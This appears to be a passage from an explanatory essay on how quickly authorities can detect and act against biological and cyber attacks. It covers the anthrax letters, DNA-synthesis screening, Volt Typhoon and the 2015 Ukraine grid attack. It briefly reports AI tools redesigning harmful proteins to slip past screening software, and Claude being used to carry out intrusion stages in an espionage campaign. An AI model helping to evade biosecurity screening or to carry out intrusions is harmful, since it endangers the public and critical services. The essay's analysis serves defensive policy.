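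Attribution took longer still. The second letters were mailed five days after the first diagnosis, so the FBI would have had to find the sender in less than a week to prevent them. In August 2002 the attorney general publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and the government later paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. An official with the power to use force immediately in 2002 might well have used it on him. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

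A delay in detection does more harm when the disease is contagious, because the number of cases grows in the meantime. In many places in March 2020, COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days. At that rate, waiting nine hours for an official's approval adds about 9 per cent to the number of infections, while sixteen days of unnoticed spread multiplies it by about 40. Earlier detection would therefore prevent far more infections than faster approval, unless approval itself takes weeks.

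### Stopping a biological attack before it starts

Someone preparing a biological attack has to get through several stages, and different people have a chance to notice at each:

| Stage | Who could intervene |
|---|---|
| Looking for knowledge or help | colleagues, teachers and AI companies can report what they see |
| Obtaining an organism or its DNA | laboratories can check who has access, and DNA suppliers can screen orders |
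| Producing it | inspectors can visit laboratories, and suppliers can question odd purchases |
| Delivering it | police can make an arrest, and sensors may detect a release |
| The days before people fall ill | health officials can treat or isolate those exposed |

The earlier stages leave the most time to respond, usually weeks or more, but the evidence is weaker. A worrying question to a chatbot or an unusual purchase nearly always has an innocent explanation, and conclusive evidence may not appear until someone is already in hospital.

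DNA-synthesis screening concerns the second stage. Researchers order custom DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms, and they also check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. If the software finds a match, the company can hold the order while an expert reviews it.

This arrangement removes most of the problem of decision latency, because the attacker has to wait for the company to approve the order and ship the DNA. The company can take another week to decide without losing anything, and if it holds an order by mistake, an honest researcher loses some time.

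Screening has large gaps, though. Much of it has been voluntary, so a customer can look for a company that doesn't screen. An American framework published in 2024 applied to researchers with federal funding, and in May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Screening software can also miss dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised their sequences. After their makers updated them, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to work.

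Screening would not have stopped the 2001 letters either because, according to the FBI, Ivins already had the spores from his work at an army laboratory. The relevant check was the one for his security clearance. A panel of psychiatrists who studied his records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him. That evidence existed years before the letters, so here too the authorities had plenty of time but did not put the information together.

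### Volt Typhoon's hidden access

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that American officials say works for the Chinese state. China denies this. The group broke into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and did little there beyond keeping its access.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2019 or before | the group gains access to some of the networks, by the agencies' later estimate |
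| 24 May 2023 | Microsoft and security agencies from five countries reveal the group's activity |
| December 2023 | a federal court authorises the FBI to clean hijacked routers |
| 31 January 2024 | the Justice Department announces the router operation |
| 7 February 2024 | American agencies and their allies warn that the group has kept access to some victims for at least five years |

The group was hard to find because it used little malicious software. It logged in with stolen passwords and used the administration tools already on each machine, so its activity looked like that of the organisation's own staff. It also sent its traffic through a botnet of old routers in American homes and small offices, which made its connections appear to come from ordinary customers. The AI agents that Britain's NCSC described in 2026 left more signs of their activity.

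Detection therefore took years longer than any other step. A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned that intruders were in its network when the FBI called in November 2023. The intruders had been there for more than 300 days. Like Hugging Face, the utility could remove them from its own machines without asking a court.

Only the botnet required a warrant, since the routers belonged to other people. About six months passed between the public disclosure and the court's order. The FBI probably spent most of that time investigating and preparing, since it had to understand the malware and test its commands on the same types of router. The operation deleted the malware and blocked the routers from reconnecting to the botnet, but restarting a router undid the protection. A warrant in May would have taken away one way for the group to hide half a year earlier, but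 it would not have removed the group from any power or water company, because the botnet only concealed the connections.

In the February 2024 warning, the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war with the United States. Some of its targets had little value for espionage, but the group had looked for ways to move from office computers to the systems that control physical equipment.

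Such an attack takes a long time to prepare, because the intruder must steal passwords, learn how the network fits together and work out which controls do what, but very little time to carry out. In Ukraine, hackers spent at least six months inside the networks of electricity companies before 23 December 2015. That afternoon they struck three companies within about half an hour of one another, opening circuit breakers remotely and cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. An engineer who saw the mouse pointer moving by itself had no time to get permission to act, and would not have known what action to request.

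The time to harm in a case like Volt Typhoon depends on when the attacker chooses to strike. That could be ten minutes or ten years after someone finds the intruder, and a defender who finds one foothold cannot tell how many others remain. Defenders also can't rely on the preparation staying slow. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, Claude completed individual stages of an intrusion in hours, though controlling a power station, whether to run it safely or to damage it, takes knowledge that an office network doesn't contain.

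A utility's preparation matters more than how fast it could get a warrant during an attack. The Ukrainian companies restored power within about six hours because they still had staff who could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. A more automated company might have taken longer.
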